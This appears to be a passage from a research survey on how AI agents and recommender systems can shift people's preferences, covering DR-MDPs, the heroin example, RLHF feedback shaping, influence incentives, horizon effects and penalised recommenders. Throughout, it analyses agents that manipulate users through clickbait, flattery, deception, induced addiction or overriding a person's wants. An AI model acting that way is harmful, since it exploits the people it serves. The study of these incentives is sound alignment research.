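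Diana's ratings and transitions are the same as Bob's. Yet many people who would side with natural Bob would also side with energised Diana, though others would find it paternalistic to nudge a tired woman who wants to be left alone. A general rule that considers only the ratings and transitions must either leave both people alone, so that Diana stays on the couch, or influence both, so that Diana exercises but Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist.

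One response is that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes exercise different from conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on this incompleteness, but doubt that designers could list everything relevant or get people to express it as ratings. For two simple cases, a designer can write an objective that handles each separately. But the designer then has to judge which influence is acceptable, and would need to do so again for every hobby, travel plan and political party that a recommender system might promote.

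### What the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function and all the transition probabilities. They sketch a procedure for learning these in practice, which groups people who are in the same preference state, learns one reward function for each group, and estimates the transitions from records of how people's preferences changed. It works only if different people can share a preference state and change in the same ways, and if the records show which state each person was in. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their main point, since even designers who knew all of a person's reward functions would not know which to optimize. They are right that full knowledge would not settle this choice, but anyone who wants to build a system from a DR-MDP still needs estimates of the reward functions and transition probabilities.

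The restriction to reachable preference states also affects the results. People may aspire to judge as a calm and fully informed version of themselves would, but if no policy can bring that version about, its ratings don't affect whether a DR-MDP is ambiguous. Including them could make an unambiguous case ambiguous, but never the reverse, because a policy would have one more reward function to satisfy. Which states are reachable also depends on how persuasive the agent is. If the conspiracy theories had no effect on Bob, his influenced state would be unreachable, and doing nothing would be optimal under his only reachable reward function.

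The model also can't directly express preferences about one's own preferences, because R_θ rates changes in the world state and takes neither θ_t nor θ_{t+1} as an input. Natural Bob's −100 might mean that he finds conspiracy theories unpleasant to read, or that he dreads becoming someone who believes them. The model can't distinguish the two, because in this example the same action always exposes him to the theories and converts him. The difference would matter if the system could convert Bob in a more pleasant way, since he would then object only if he dreaded conversion itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let reward functions rate the change from one reward function to another.

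Kanwal and Tran, who build on the DR-MDP, give such preferences an explicit place by dividing a person's preferences into layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, long-term commitments tied to identity (including views about one's own motives), and abstract values. They propose that an AI system should aim for a person's preferences to develop over time in a way that, among other conditions, remains coherent, has the person's reflective endorsement and is protected from manipulation. But layers can conflict at a single moment, as when Alice's wish for fast food conflicts with her commitment to her health. A designer who adopts this richer description therefore has to decide which layer's rating counts even when Alice has not changed.

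## Changed feedback, changed beliefs and changed values

A lie, a missed lunch and a religious conversion can all change a person's preference state θ_t. An agent can also tamper with the feedback it learns from without changing the person. These cases seem to call for different responses. If Alice orders fast food because her assistant told her it was healthy, the assistant should presumably tell her the truth, but if she orders it because she has stopped caring about her health, there may be no mistake to correct.

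### Four things an agent can alter

One way to separate the cases is to divide θ_t into the person's beliefs b_t, passing conditions c_t such as hunger and mood, and values v_t. Values here are the part of the person's ranking of fully described outcomes that stays the same across passing conditions. The feedback D_t depends on all three parts and on how the agent asks for it. Each kind of change then corresponds to a different intervention.

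| What the agent alters | What stays fixed | Example | What would reverse the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, D_t | Beliefs, condition and values | The agent edits a two-star rating to five stars | Restoring the record |
| Beliefs, b_t | Condition and values | The agent says that a salty meal is low in salt | Telling the person the truth |
| Passing condition, c_t | Beliefs and values | The agent schedules meetings through lunch | A meal |
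| Values, v_t | Beliefs and condition | The person comes to care more about adventure than security | Only a further change of values |

A modeller can change one of these variables and hold the rest constant, but real influence often changes several at once. Even the edited rating can change the person's beliefs if they later see the five stars and wrongly conclude that they must have enjoyed the film.

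Flattery could change a user's feedback, beliefs, mood or values. Suppose a chatbot praises a user's weak short story and the user gives the chatbot a high rating. The user may only be returning the politeness, in which case only the feedback has changed. They may believe the praise, or they may be in a temporary good mood. After months of such praise, they may come to value it above honest criticism.

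A misleading frame creates a false belief if it suggests a risk that doesn't exist. Kahneman and Tversky's medical experiments are harder to classify, because the descriptions in terms of survival and mortality were both true. If people rate the treatment the same after seeing both descriptions side by side, the frame seems to have changed their answers but not their values. But if, as Kanwal and Tran hold, asking can itself form a preference, there may have been no earlier preference for the frame to distort.

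False beliefs are easier to identify when they concern a checkable fact, such as whether a dish contains salt, than when they concern a person's own tastes. Someone who expects to hate living abroad, but moves and loves it, may have been wrong about their tastes or may have acquired new ones after arriving.

Satiation looks like a passing condition. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want an assistant to serve another. That person still values breakfast when hungry. Addiction is harder to classify, because cravings come and go within hours but may recur for years. Adolescence also lasts for years, and few people would call a teenager's tastes a passing condition. Convention partly determines how long a condition can last before it counts as a value.

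Education usually changes both beliefs and values. A history course may teach a student new facts that lead them to care about people they had never thought of. Taking those facts away would not correct any error. Classifying a change under the four-way distinction does not settle whether a change of values is acceptable.

### Why behaviour cannot settle which one changed

An observer could use the last column of the table as a set of tests, by correcting the belief or providing the meal and seeing whether the rating changes back. The results are informative only if the observer already assumes something about how people turn values into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this for a simpler, two-part division.

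"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with that policy if p(R) = π. The paper proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

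Suppose Alice orders fast food every evening. She may like it and choose sensibly, or she may hate it and choose as badly as she can. She may also have no preferences at all and order out of habit. All three explanations predict the same orders.

More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including after someone has corrected the person's belief or given them a meal. If Alice stops ordering burgers after she learns how salty they are, the observer can conclude that she had a false belief, or equally that she values burgers until someone mentions salt. A planner can contain beliefs and temporary conditions as well as biases, so the same difficulty applies to the four-way distinction.

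Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy itself:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else
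- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

A sensible account of a person needs far more detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would need to reproduce such differences and classify them as errors. Choosing the simplest account doesn't even distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner gives a pair that fits the same behavior and is about as complex.

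The argument about simplicity is less secure than the theorem. It measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and that length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. An observer who could look inside the decision process might need fewer of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a full house and calls a confident opponent. The player may want the money and call because the hand is strong, or may want the opponent to win and call because the opponent's confidence suggests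 an even better hand. The call fits both aims, even though they are opposites. Examining the player's reasoning could show whether the player relied on the cards or on the opponent's manner. For a human player, though, someone would still have to establish which brain activity represents the cards.

### The heroin example

Stuart Armstrong's earlier post *Heroin model* (2016) works through a case in which the wrong assumption leads an agent to do harm. An AI system can force heroin on a person or refrain. The person will desperately seek more if given heroin, but will otherwise make moderate efforts to avoid it. The system assumes that what the person wants is fixed, that it cannot influence this, and that the person acts rationally on it. It considers the following possibilities, among others.

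| What the person may want | Value of forcing heroin | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants to avoid it | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly wants to avoid it | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly wants it | 2 | −2 |
| Strongly wants it if forced to take it, mildly wants to avoid it otherwise | 2 | 1 |

At first the system knows little about how people behave. It gives each of the first two rows a probability of 0.45, because they are simple and it has a rough idea that people think heroin is bad. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to the third row, forcing heroin would have an expected value of

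0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

and refraining would have an expected value of 1.15. The system refrains.

The system then learns exactly how the person would behave in each case. If the person is rational, only the fourth row fits both facts. Forcing heroin is now worth 2 and refraining is worth 1, so the system forces heroin on the person, which is much worse than what it did when its predictions were less accurate.

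A designer could instead assume that forced heroin makes anyone seek more of it, whatever they wanted before. The desperate search would then be no evidence about what the person wants. The system would learn only from the mild avoidance, and because it prefers simple explanations, it would favour the second row and refrain. Both assumptions predict the same behaviour, so the system cannot determine which to use by observing the person.

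A commenter on *Heroin model* objected that the person's behaviour doesn't determine the system's choice, even if they are rational. If the value of forcing heroin in the fourth row were 3 lower, at −1, the person would behave the same way, since they never choose whether the system forces the drug on them, but the system would refrain. Armstrong replied that in the model, the desperate search counted as a sign of high reward. The commenter asked why it was not a sign that going without had become painful, and Armstrong granted the point. The example therefore shows that a system could reach the harmful conclusion from accurate predictions, but not that every such system would.

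Another commenter described a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Nobody gains by taking it once, but anyone who has taken it has good reason to continue. Their values stay the same and they have no false beliefs. Only their condition has changed, but they behave like someone who has come to love the drug. In a third variant, a single sock replaces the heroin, and the person then looks for another sock. This case has the same formal structure, but nobody would object to it.

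An agent that can override a person's behaviour may do so even if it is nearly certain that the person's original reward function still counts. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such a case. With invented numbers, suppose the agent is 99% sure that the original function counts, and that leaving the person alone is worth 10. It could instead give the person new wants that are so easy to satisfy that doing so would be worth 100 if those wants counted. The resulting behaviour would be worth 9.9 by the original function. Overriding the person has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.8. This is more than 10, so the agent overrides the person.

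### Changing the answers and keeping the goal fixed

The opposite mistake is to see a change of values where only the feedback has changed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. The training algorithm has to assume some rule by which people's goals lead to their comparisons, and if people follow a different rule, the algorithm learns the wrong goals. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to change only people's feedback, by getting them to follow the rule that an algorithm assumes.

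Participants learned a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. It loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. They could prefer the path that collects more points, or the path with less regret, meaning that its moves give up fewer of the points that the best play would have earned. The preferred path can depend on the rule. If one path picks up a coin while heading away from the destination and another heads straight for the destination without reaching it, the first collects more points but the second has less regret.

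The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or an intervention, and measured whether the intervention made their answers fit the intended rule better. In one experiment, they showed each path's points or regret beside it. In others, they either trained people to apply a rule (in the same game or a different one) or changed only the wording of the question.

| Intervention | Intended rule | People (intervention / control) | Shift towards the intended rule |
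|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Points | 39 / 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Displaying the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Points | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, different game | Points | 10 / 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None |
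| Wording of the question | Points | 9 / 9 | Small but significant (p < 0.05) |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant |

In the wording experiment, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage the points rule, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage the regret rule. Two reworded questions were tested on ten people each in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. Neither significantly shifted answers towards the rule it was meant to encourage, and one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead significantly shifted them towards the regret rule.

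The interventions also affected what an algorithm learned. In most of the experiments, reward functions learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the control group's answers. Training people to follow the points rule in the same game had the opposite effect, although their answers fitted the rule better. Someone comparing reward functions learned before and after such an intervention could therefore mistake a difference between them for a change in what people wanted.

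Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe participants' underlying reward functions as unchanged. This is plausible because the researchers supplied the goal by teaching everyone the same scoring rules. Outside a game, people are not given scoring rules, and a new question might lead them to reconsider what they care about. Not all the interventions belong in the feedback row of the four-way table. Displaying a path's regret gives people information, so it may change their beliefs about the path as well as their answers. The wording experiment is the cleanest test of changed feedback, but it had the fewest participants and the weakest effects.

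### Whether values change at all

The economists Stigler and Becker proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". On this view, when someone's behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices, incomes or other circumstances.

One argument for this view is that an economist who can always answer "their tastes changed" can explain any behaviour after the fact, and so has no reason to look further. The view can also account for some apparent changes in taste. For example, someone who learns to love opera may have acquired the skill to get from it a kind of pleasure that they always valued.

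If the view were right, there would still be a fixed parameter θ*, and it would describe Bob's underlying tastes. His opposite ratings of conspiracy theories would both come from those tastes, combined with different beliefs and circumstances. An agent could then look for the policy that serves those tastes best, without having to choose between two versions of Bob.

A theorist who holds tastes fixed can explain any behaviour just as freely as one who lets them change, by adjusting beliefs, skills or circumstances that nobody observes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to fixed tastes, since some planner will fit the behaviour whichever reward function the theorist holds fixed. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether tastes are stable or changing.

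A more moderate position distinguishes derived preferences from fundamental ones. Alice's preference for salad is derived if she wants salad only because she thinks it will keep her healthy. If she learns that the salad contains more salt than the burger, she may switch to the burger while caring about her health as much as before. Dietrich and List (2009) write in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* that standard theory assumes all changes of preference between options come from new information in this way. They call the theory elegant, but argue that it leaves out changes caused by experiences or psychological shifts without new information.

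In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2013) model each option as having many properties, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. They call the motivating properties "motivationally salient". In their model, preferences change when a property becomes or stops being salient. For example, both taste and health may motivate Alice in the morning, so she prefers salad. By evening only taste does, so she prefers the burger. She has learned nothing in between, and would still agree that the burger is bad for her. The model also fits the medical experiments, in which one description draws attention to the people who survive and the other to those who die.

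An AI system can draw Alice's attention away from health without saying anything false, by choosing what to show her, and correcting her beliefs would not undo the effect. A defender of fixed tastes could reply that only her attention has changed, and that she would still give health the same weight if she thought about it. This reply counts attention as a circumstance, not as part of her tastes. If her attention stays away from health for an hour, the change resembles a mood, but after twenty years it is hard to say how the result differs from a change of values.

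### Where a model can draw the line

Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs, moods and values in θ_t and leave open which changes count as changes of preference. They think satiation, bodily urges and new beliefs generally should not count, but existing methods of learning reward functions don't separate these factors from preferences. These methods usually assume that people are fully informed and choose almost rationally, so they may infer that people prefer clickbait or that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

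Drawing the line would also require a value judgement. If a designer moved beliefs out of θ_t, the agent might still be able to raise its reward by deceiving the person. The designer would have to choose an objective that prevents this, such as one based on how the person would rate each step if their beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers can avoid these choices by finding a person's "true reward function". That would require either a model of human error good enough to remove every bias from the feedback, or feedback from people in an ideal state of mind. They consider both unrealistic and question whether a single true reward function exists.

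In a DR-MDP, the rating a person would give after being deceived has the same formal standing as the rating they would give when well informed. One convincing lie that the agent could tell may therefore be enough to make a problem normatively ambiguous, and the model does not record that a lie produced the resulting preference state.

Kanwal and Tran give beliefs their own variable. In the notation used here, their transition rule is

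(S_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | S_t, θ_t, b_t, A_t, m_t)

where θ_t now excludes the person's beliefs about the world, b_t. The variable m_t stands for the way the system presents information and asks questions, which designers and institutions decide, whereas the system's learned policy determines A_t. With these variables, a designer can limit how far the system distorts beliefs separately from how far it changes preferences. The designer can also separate the effects of a badly worded question from those of the policy.

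The extra variables don't solve the problem of identification. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the system can't observe θ_t or b_t and has to infer both from behaviour, feedback and language. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it can do so only with assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. The division also doesn't clearly cover every case. b_t covers beliefs about the world, so it isn't obvious where a person's beliefs about what they would enjoy belong, and hunger has no variable of its own.

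A designer can err in either direction when separating changed values from false beliefs and passing moods. If the designer counts too much as false belief or passing mood, the assistant will keep correcting Alice after she has truly stopped caring about her health. If too much counts as value, the agent may mistake a craving it caused for what the person wants, as in the heroin example. When the person is hungry, the agent can easily reduce the risk by asking again after a meal. With a religious conversion or a long addiction, asking again may never settle the matter.

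## Influence and the incentive to influence

People's preferences change even without an AI system, so a shift in Alice's tastes does not by itself show that her assistant caused it. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens to a person with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

They assume an inaction policy, π_noop, which always takes an action that amounts to doing nothing. The natural evolution of a person's preferences is the probability distribution over θ_1, …, θ_H under that policy. Another policy π influences preferences if

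P(θ_1, …, θ_H | π) ≠ P(θ_1, …, θ_H | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences preferences. If one optimal policy lets preferences evolve naturally, there is no influence incentive, although an agent might still happen to adopt an optimal policy that influences them.

Under this definition, preventing a change also counts as influence. If a teenager would have lost interest in a game and an app keeps them playing, the app has influenced them. A simpler definition would compare people with how they were at the start. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good for them, as when a news service keeps its readers informed.

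The definition counts any difference between the two distributions as influence, however small, but it misses influence that leaves the distribution unchanged. Suppose Alice has an even chance of becoming a vegetarian on her own, and an agent tosses a coin and persuades her to become one or not, depending on the result. The agent now determines what she becomes, but the definition does not count this as influence because her chance of becoming a vegetarian is still even.

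### What counts as doing nothing

For many systems, it isn't clear what the inaction policy would be. Studies of how social media algorithms amplify content face the same problem. Carroll and colleagues note that these studies most often compare an algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed, but some use random recommendations, a different recommender system or no platform at all. An algorithm could influence a user relative to one of these baselines but not another.

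The word "natural" also suggests more approval than the definition supports. Diana's natural evolution leaves her tired on the couch. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what if users became more polarised without the system than with it. Under the definition, a system that slowed this polarisation would be influencing users, and one that left it alone would not.

The baseline also starts from θ_1, whatever produced it. If someone has used a recommender system for ten years, the natural evolution from today begins with tastes that the system helped to form, and the definition covers only influence from today onward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, but think the concept is still useful for theoretical analysis. They see more reason for caution about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define.

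### Side effects and control

The instrumental control incentive defined earlier depends on whether utility would change if the agent's choice affected the world only through the person's preferences. Everitt and colleagues point out that it leaves out side effects, even those that every optimal policy has. The influence incentive includes them.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference between an influence incentive and a control incentive with an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. In Bob's case, the best policy would be to toss a fair coin at each step to decide whether to show him conspiracy theories. From the second step on, he would have an even chance of being in the influenced state, whereas under inaction he would never be in it. The agent therefore has an influence incentive, but it has no control incentive because nothing about Bob affects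 its reward.

There can also be a control incentive without an influence incentive. Suppose a system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings at the time over just two steps. That is too short for converting him to raise the total, so the only optimal policy is to do nothing, and there is no influence incentive. The test for a control incentive on the first decision holds the second action fixed at doing nothing, which gives a total of 20. If the first action had changed Bob's preferences but the first rating had stayed the same, he would have rated the second step at −100 instead of 10, for a total of −90. The totals differ, so there is a control incentive, and it favours leaving Bob as he is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy.

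Which definition is more useful depends partly on whether side effects are harmless. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses "stability" for the assumption that an agent is safe if it has no systematic incentive to influence some part of the world, even if it affects that part by accident. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because, they argue, many real settings do not seem stable in this sense, and they cite a simulated recommender system from that same paper.

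The broader definition has a drawback, because almost any system that deals with people will influence them. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful only if it changes what students believe. Finding an influence incentive therefore doesn't show that a system is badly designed, and someone still has to judge the influence itself.

### A theorem for two preference states

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system that maximises the ratings people give at the time has an influence incentive if its horizon is long enough. The theorem concerns a DR-MDP with finitely many states and only two preference states, an original one, θ°, and an influenced one, θ′. Actions have deterministic outcomes. The person starts in θ° and moves to θ′, irreversibly, only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable world state.

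Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average rating per step over an endless run that starts in world state s and preference state θ and follows policy π. Each rating comes from the preferences the person has at that step. Let s′ be the world state just after the influence action. The theorem requires a policy π for which

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π°, s_1, θ°) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π° that never change the person's preferences, and ε is a positive number. In words, the average rating after influence must be higher than the best average the agent can achieve without it. If so, every optimal policy for a sufficiently long horizon takes the influence action.

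The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the required world state, takes the influence action and then follows π. The agent may lose some reward on the way, but this loss is fixed, while the advantage afterwards grows with every additional step. If the loss is C and the average advantage per step is g, the agent's lead after h steps is roughly gh − C, which is positive once h exceeds C/g. A policy without influence may beat its long-run average for a while, but only by a limited amount, because with finitely many states a long run consists mostly of repeated loops.

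Bob's case does not meet the conditions, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the system would score 110 points less on the first step than if it had left him alone, and 90 points more on each later step, so it would be ahead from the third step.

The theorem doesn't say how long the horizon must be in general. If the advantage were 0.1 points per step, for example, recovering the same 110 points would take 1,100 steps, which may be longer than anyone uses the system. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Real people change less predictably than the theorem assumes, and they can change back. The result also covers welcome influence, such as helping someone learn to enjoy exercise. It assumes that ratings from the two preference states share a common scale, which is doubtful for the stern and generous states.

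### What the horizon changes

Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon makes influence more or less likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

One effect of a longer horizon is to add possible forms of influence without removing any. If a form of influence takes twenty steps, an agent trained on runs of ten steps can never carry it out in training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which can't addict a user in a single step but might do so over many.

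The horizon also affects whether influence is worthwhile, because an agent could use the time it spends changing someone's preferences to earn reward from the preferences they already have. Converting Bob, for instance, is worthwhile only if the horizon is at least three.

Finally, influence may have harmful effects that appear only later, and a short horizon leaves them out. The paper's main example is clickbait, whose misleading headlines get attention now but leave users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user rates clickbait 3 and ordinary news 2. After one piece of clickbait, the user permanently loses trust and rates clickbait 0 and ordinary news 1. A system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait first, because 3 is more than 2, and ordinary news after that. Over ten steps, its total is 3 + 9 × 1 = 12, while a system that always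 shows ordinary news gets 20.

In this example, "horizon" means how many steps ahead the system looks each time it acts, not the length of the whole run. If the run lasted only one step, its only preference state would be θ_1, which no action can affect, so by the formal definition there would be no influence. The distinction also matters for longer horizons. An agent that knows the run will end after ten steps does best to show ordinary news nine times and clickbait at the last step, for a total of 21. An agent that always looks two steps ahead keeps postponing the clickbait and shows ordinary news every time.

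The example also depends on the choice of baseline. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a recommender based on upvotes to show it by default, and they describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, showing ordinary news would count as influence.

### An incentive that comes and goes

All three effects appear in a numerical example in the paper's appendix. The agent chooses at the start whether to leave a person alone or influence them, and must repeat that action at every step. If the agent leaves them alone, the person rates each step at 1. If the agent tries to influence them, they rate the first two steps at −10 each. Their preferences then change, and they rate the third step at 9, the fourth at 8, and each later step one point lower than the last. The example could describe an app that pesters someone for two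 days until they are hooked on a game, which they then enjoy a little less each day.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without influence | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Leave alone |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 3 | −11 | 3 | Leave alone |
| 4 | −3 | 4 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 11 | 25 | 11 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
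| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

For any horizon H of at least 3, the total with influence is

−20 + 9 + 8 + … + (12 − H) = −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41

and the total without influence is H. With a horizon of one, the agent cannot change the person's preferences at all. With a horizon of two it can, but only by the end of the run, when it is too late to benefit. Influence first becomes optimal at a horizon of 6. At 16 it stops being optimal, and it never becomes optimal again, because the later ratings keep falling. The theorem's condition fails here, since the long-run average is lower after influence.

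A designer who saw this agent influencing people at a horizon of ten could therefore stop it by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to sixteen. In practice the designer would not know these thresholds, and a real system can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system for which a longer horizon removes the incentive to use clickbait but gives the system time to encourage addiction.

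They also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. With influence, the person rates every step at 1. Without it, the person rates the first step slightly above 0 and later steps at 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. They expect such repeated reversals to be very rare in practice.

### The case for short-sighted systems

A system that counts only its immediate reward gains nothing from changing a person in ways that increase only its later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes this argument for short-sighted learning, but also shows that such learning is hard to implement. An environment can contain an incentive that a learner does not respond to because it ignores the future, and a change to the training method can make the learner respond to it.

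The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. At each step, an agent that cooperates loses half a point immediately and gains one point at the next step. An agent that counts only the present reward should therefore always defect, and a basic learning algorithm almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often cooperated. Each learner was still updated only on its immediate reward. But by the time the algorithm compared the learners, those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits, so the algorithm copied them.

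Another standard method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, an agent set to ignore all future reward cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it mostly cooperated right after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. Q-learning could therefore credit the current action with the benefit of the previous one.

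Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that if a learner gave up immediate reward for a future benefit, another learner would receive that benefit. This greatly reduced cooperation in the test, but a similar method did not work well in their simulated news recommender.

A system may also have a long horizon without appearing to. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how long it expected the user's session to last. It chose one video at a time, but the quantity it maximised depended on everything the user watched afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system approaches the best long-horizon policy if a company repeatedly deploys it, records the results and retrains it, provided its predictions become accurate enough. They caution that real predictions are imperfect and that users and content keep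 changing. Still, a designer who wants a short-sighted system has to check what its metrics measure and how the company retrains it, as well as how far ahead it plans.

Even a truly short-sighted system can use influence that works in one step, such as clickbait or flattery in a chatbot's reply. Platforms have considered longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tested this successfully. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that longer horizons also make slower forms of manipulation possible, and that these are likely to be harder to detect. Short horizons are therefore preferable where gradual influence is the main danger and someone can watch for the quicker kind. Recommender companies have already had to demote clickbait and angry posts.

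A short horizon also removes the incentive for slow influence that people want. A maths tutor rewarded only for a student's satisfaction with the current exercise has no reason to set one that is frustrating today but useful next month. Adding an overseer's judgement of the exercise's later value to the reward, as in MONA, could restore some of that incentive.

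## Experiments on simulated users and on real people

Even if an objective rewards influencing people, a system trained on it may not learn to do so. To test whether ordinary training methods produce this behavior, researchers have mostly used simulated people, whose preferences they can inspect and whom they cannot harm. But the researchers have to write the rules for how simulated people change, so the results show how an algorithm responds to those rules, but not whether real people follow them.

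### A penalty for shifting preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated the users of a recommender system. At each step, a user sees a set of items and picks one. One list of numbers, u_t, represents the user's preferences, and another, x_t, represents the chosen item. The item's value to the user, which the paper calls engagement, is the dot product u_t · x_t. Users choose partly at random but favor items with high engagement.

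The rule for preference change adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. Simulated users form expectations about what the system will show them and drift towards tastes that those items would satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have. The researchers expressed preferences as an angle and started everyone near 130 degrees. They made users choose less randomly when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees. Less random choices bring more engagement, so the system could increase engagement by moving users' preferences to one of those regions.

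The researchers compared a myopic system, which maximised engagement at the current step, with one that used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise it over a whole run. They then added a penalty for shifting preferences. It compares the engagement r that a user gets from the chosen items with the engagement that two "safe" sets of preferences would have given for the same items. One set is the user's initial preferences, which give r_0. The other is the preferences that the user would have developed if the system had recommended items at random, which give r_rnd. Random recommendation thus serves as the inaction policy. Subtracting the two differences with weights a and b gives

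r − a(r − r_0) − b(r − r_rnd) = (1 − a − b)r + a·r_0 + b·r_rnd

The three terms on the right had equal weight in the experiments, so the penalised systems maximised their sum. The table shows totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic | RL | Myopic with penalty | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
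| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the RL system earned the most engagement by driving users into one region, where they chose items that had no value under their initial preferences. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but less far. With the penalty, the preferences of the RL system's users stayed much closer to both safe sets. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, although a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%. The high sum in the last column is weak evidence that users were better off, because that system was maximising the sum.

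A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also tried to learn them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories to predict a user's next choice, and used it to estimate the user's preferences as well. A penalised RL system trained entirely on this learned model scored 15.52 by the users' true preferences, close to the 16.05 in the table. The learned model was less accurate for the harmful, unpenalised system, with an estimated sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates put the two systems in the right order but understated the difference between them.

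The network was not given a model of how preferences change, but it relied on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. The estimates were still good when the researchers used a somewhat mistaken assumption. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that real users may change in more complicated ways.

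The penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. When the baseline is doing nothing, showing a conspiracy theory to an already converted Bob scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, while leaving natural Bob alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. The system therefore leaves him alone, as most people would want. Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, so the system also leaves her on the couch. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless policies, and they present it as a cautious default for designers who cannot say which changes are good.

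### A recommender that polarises its users

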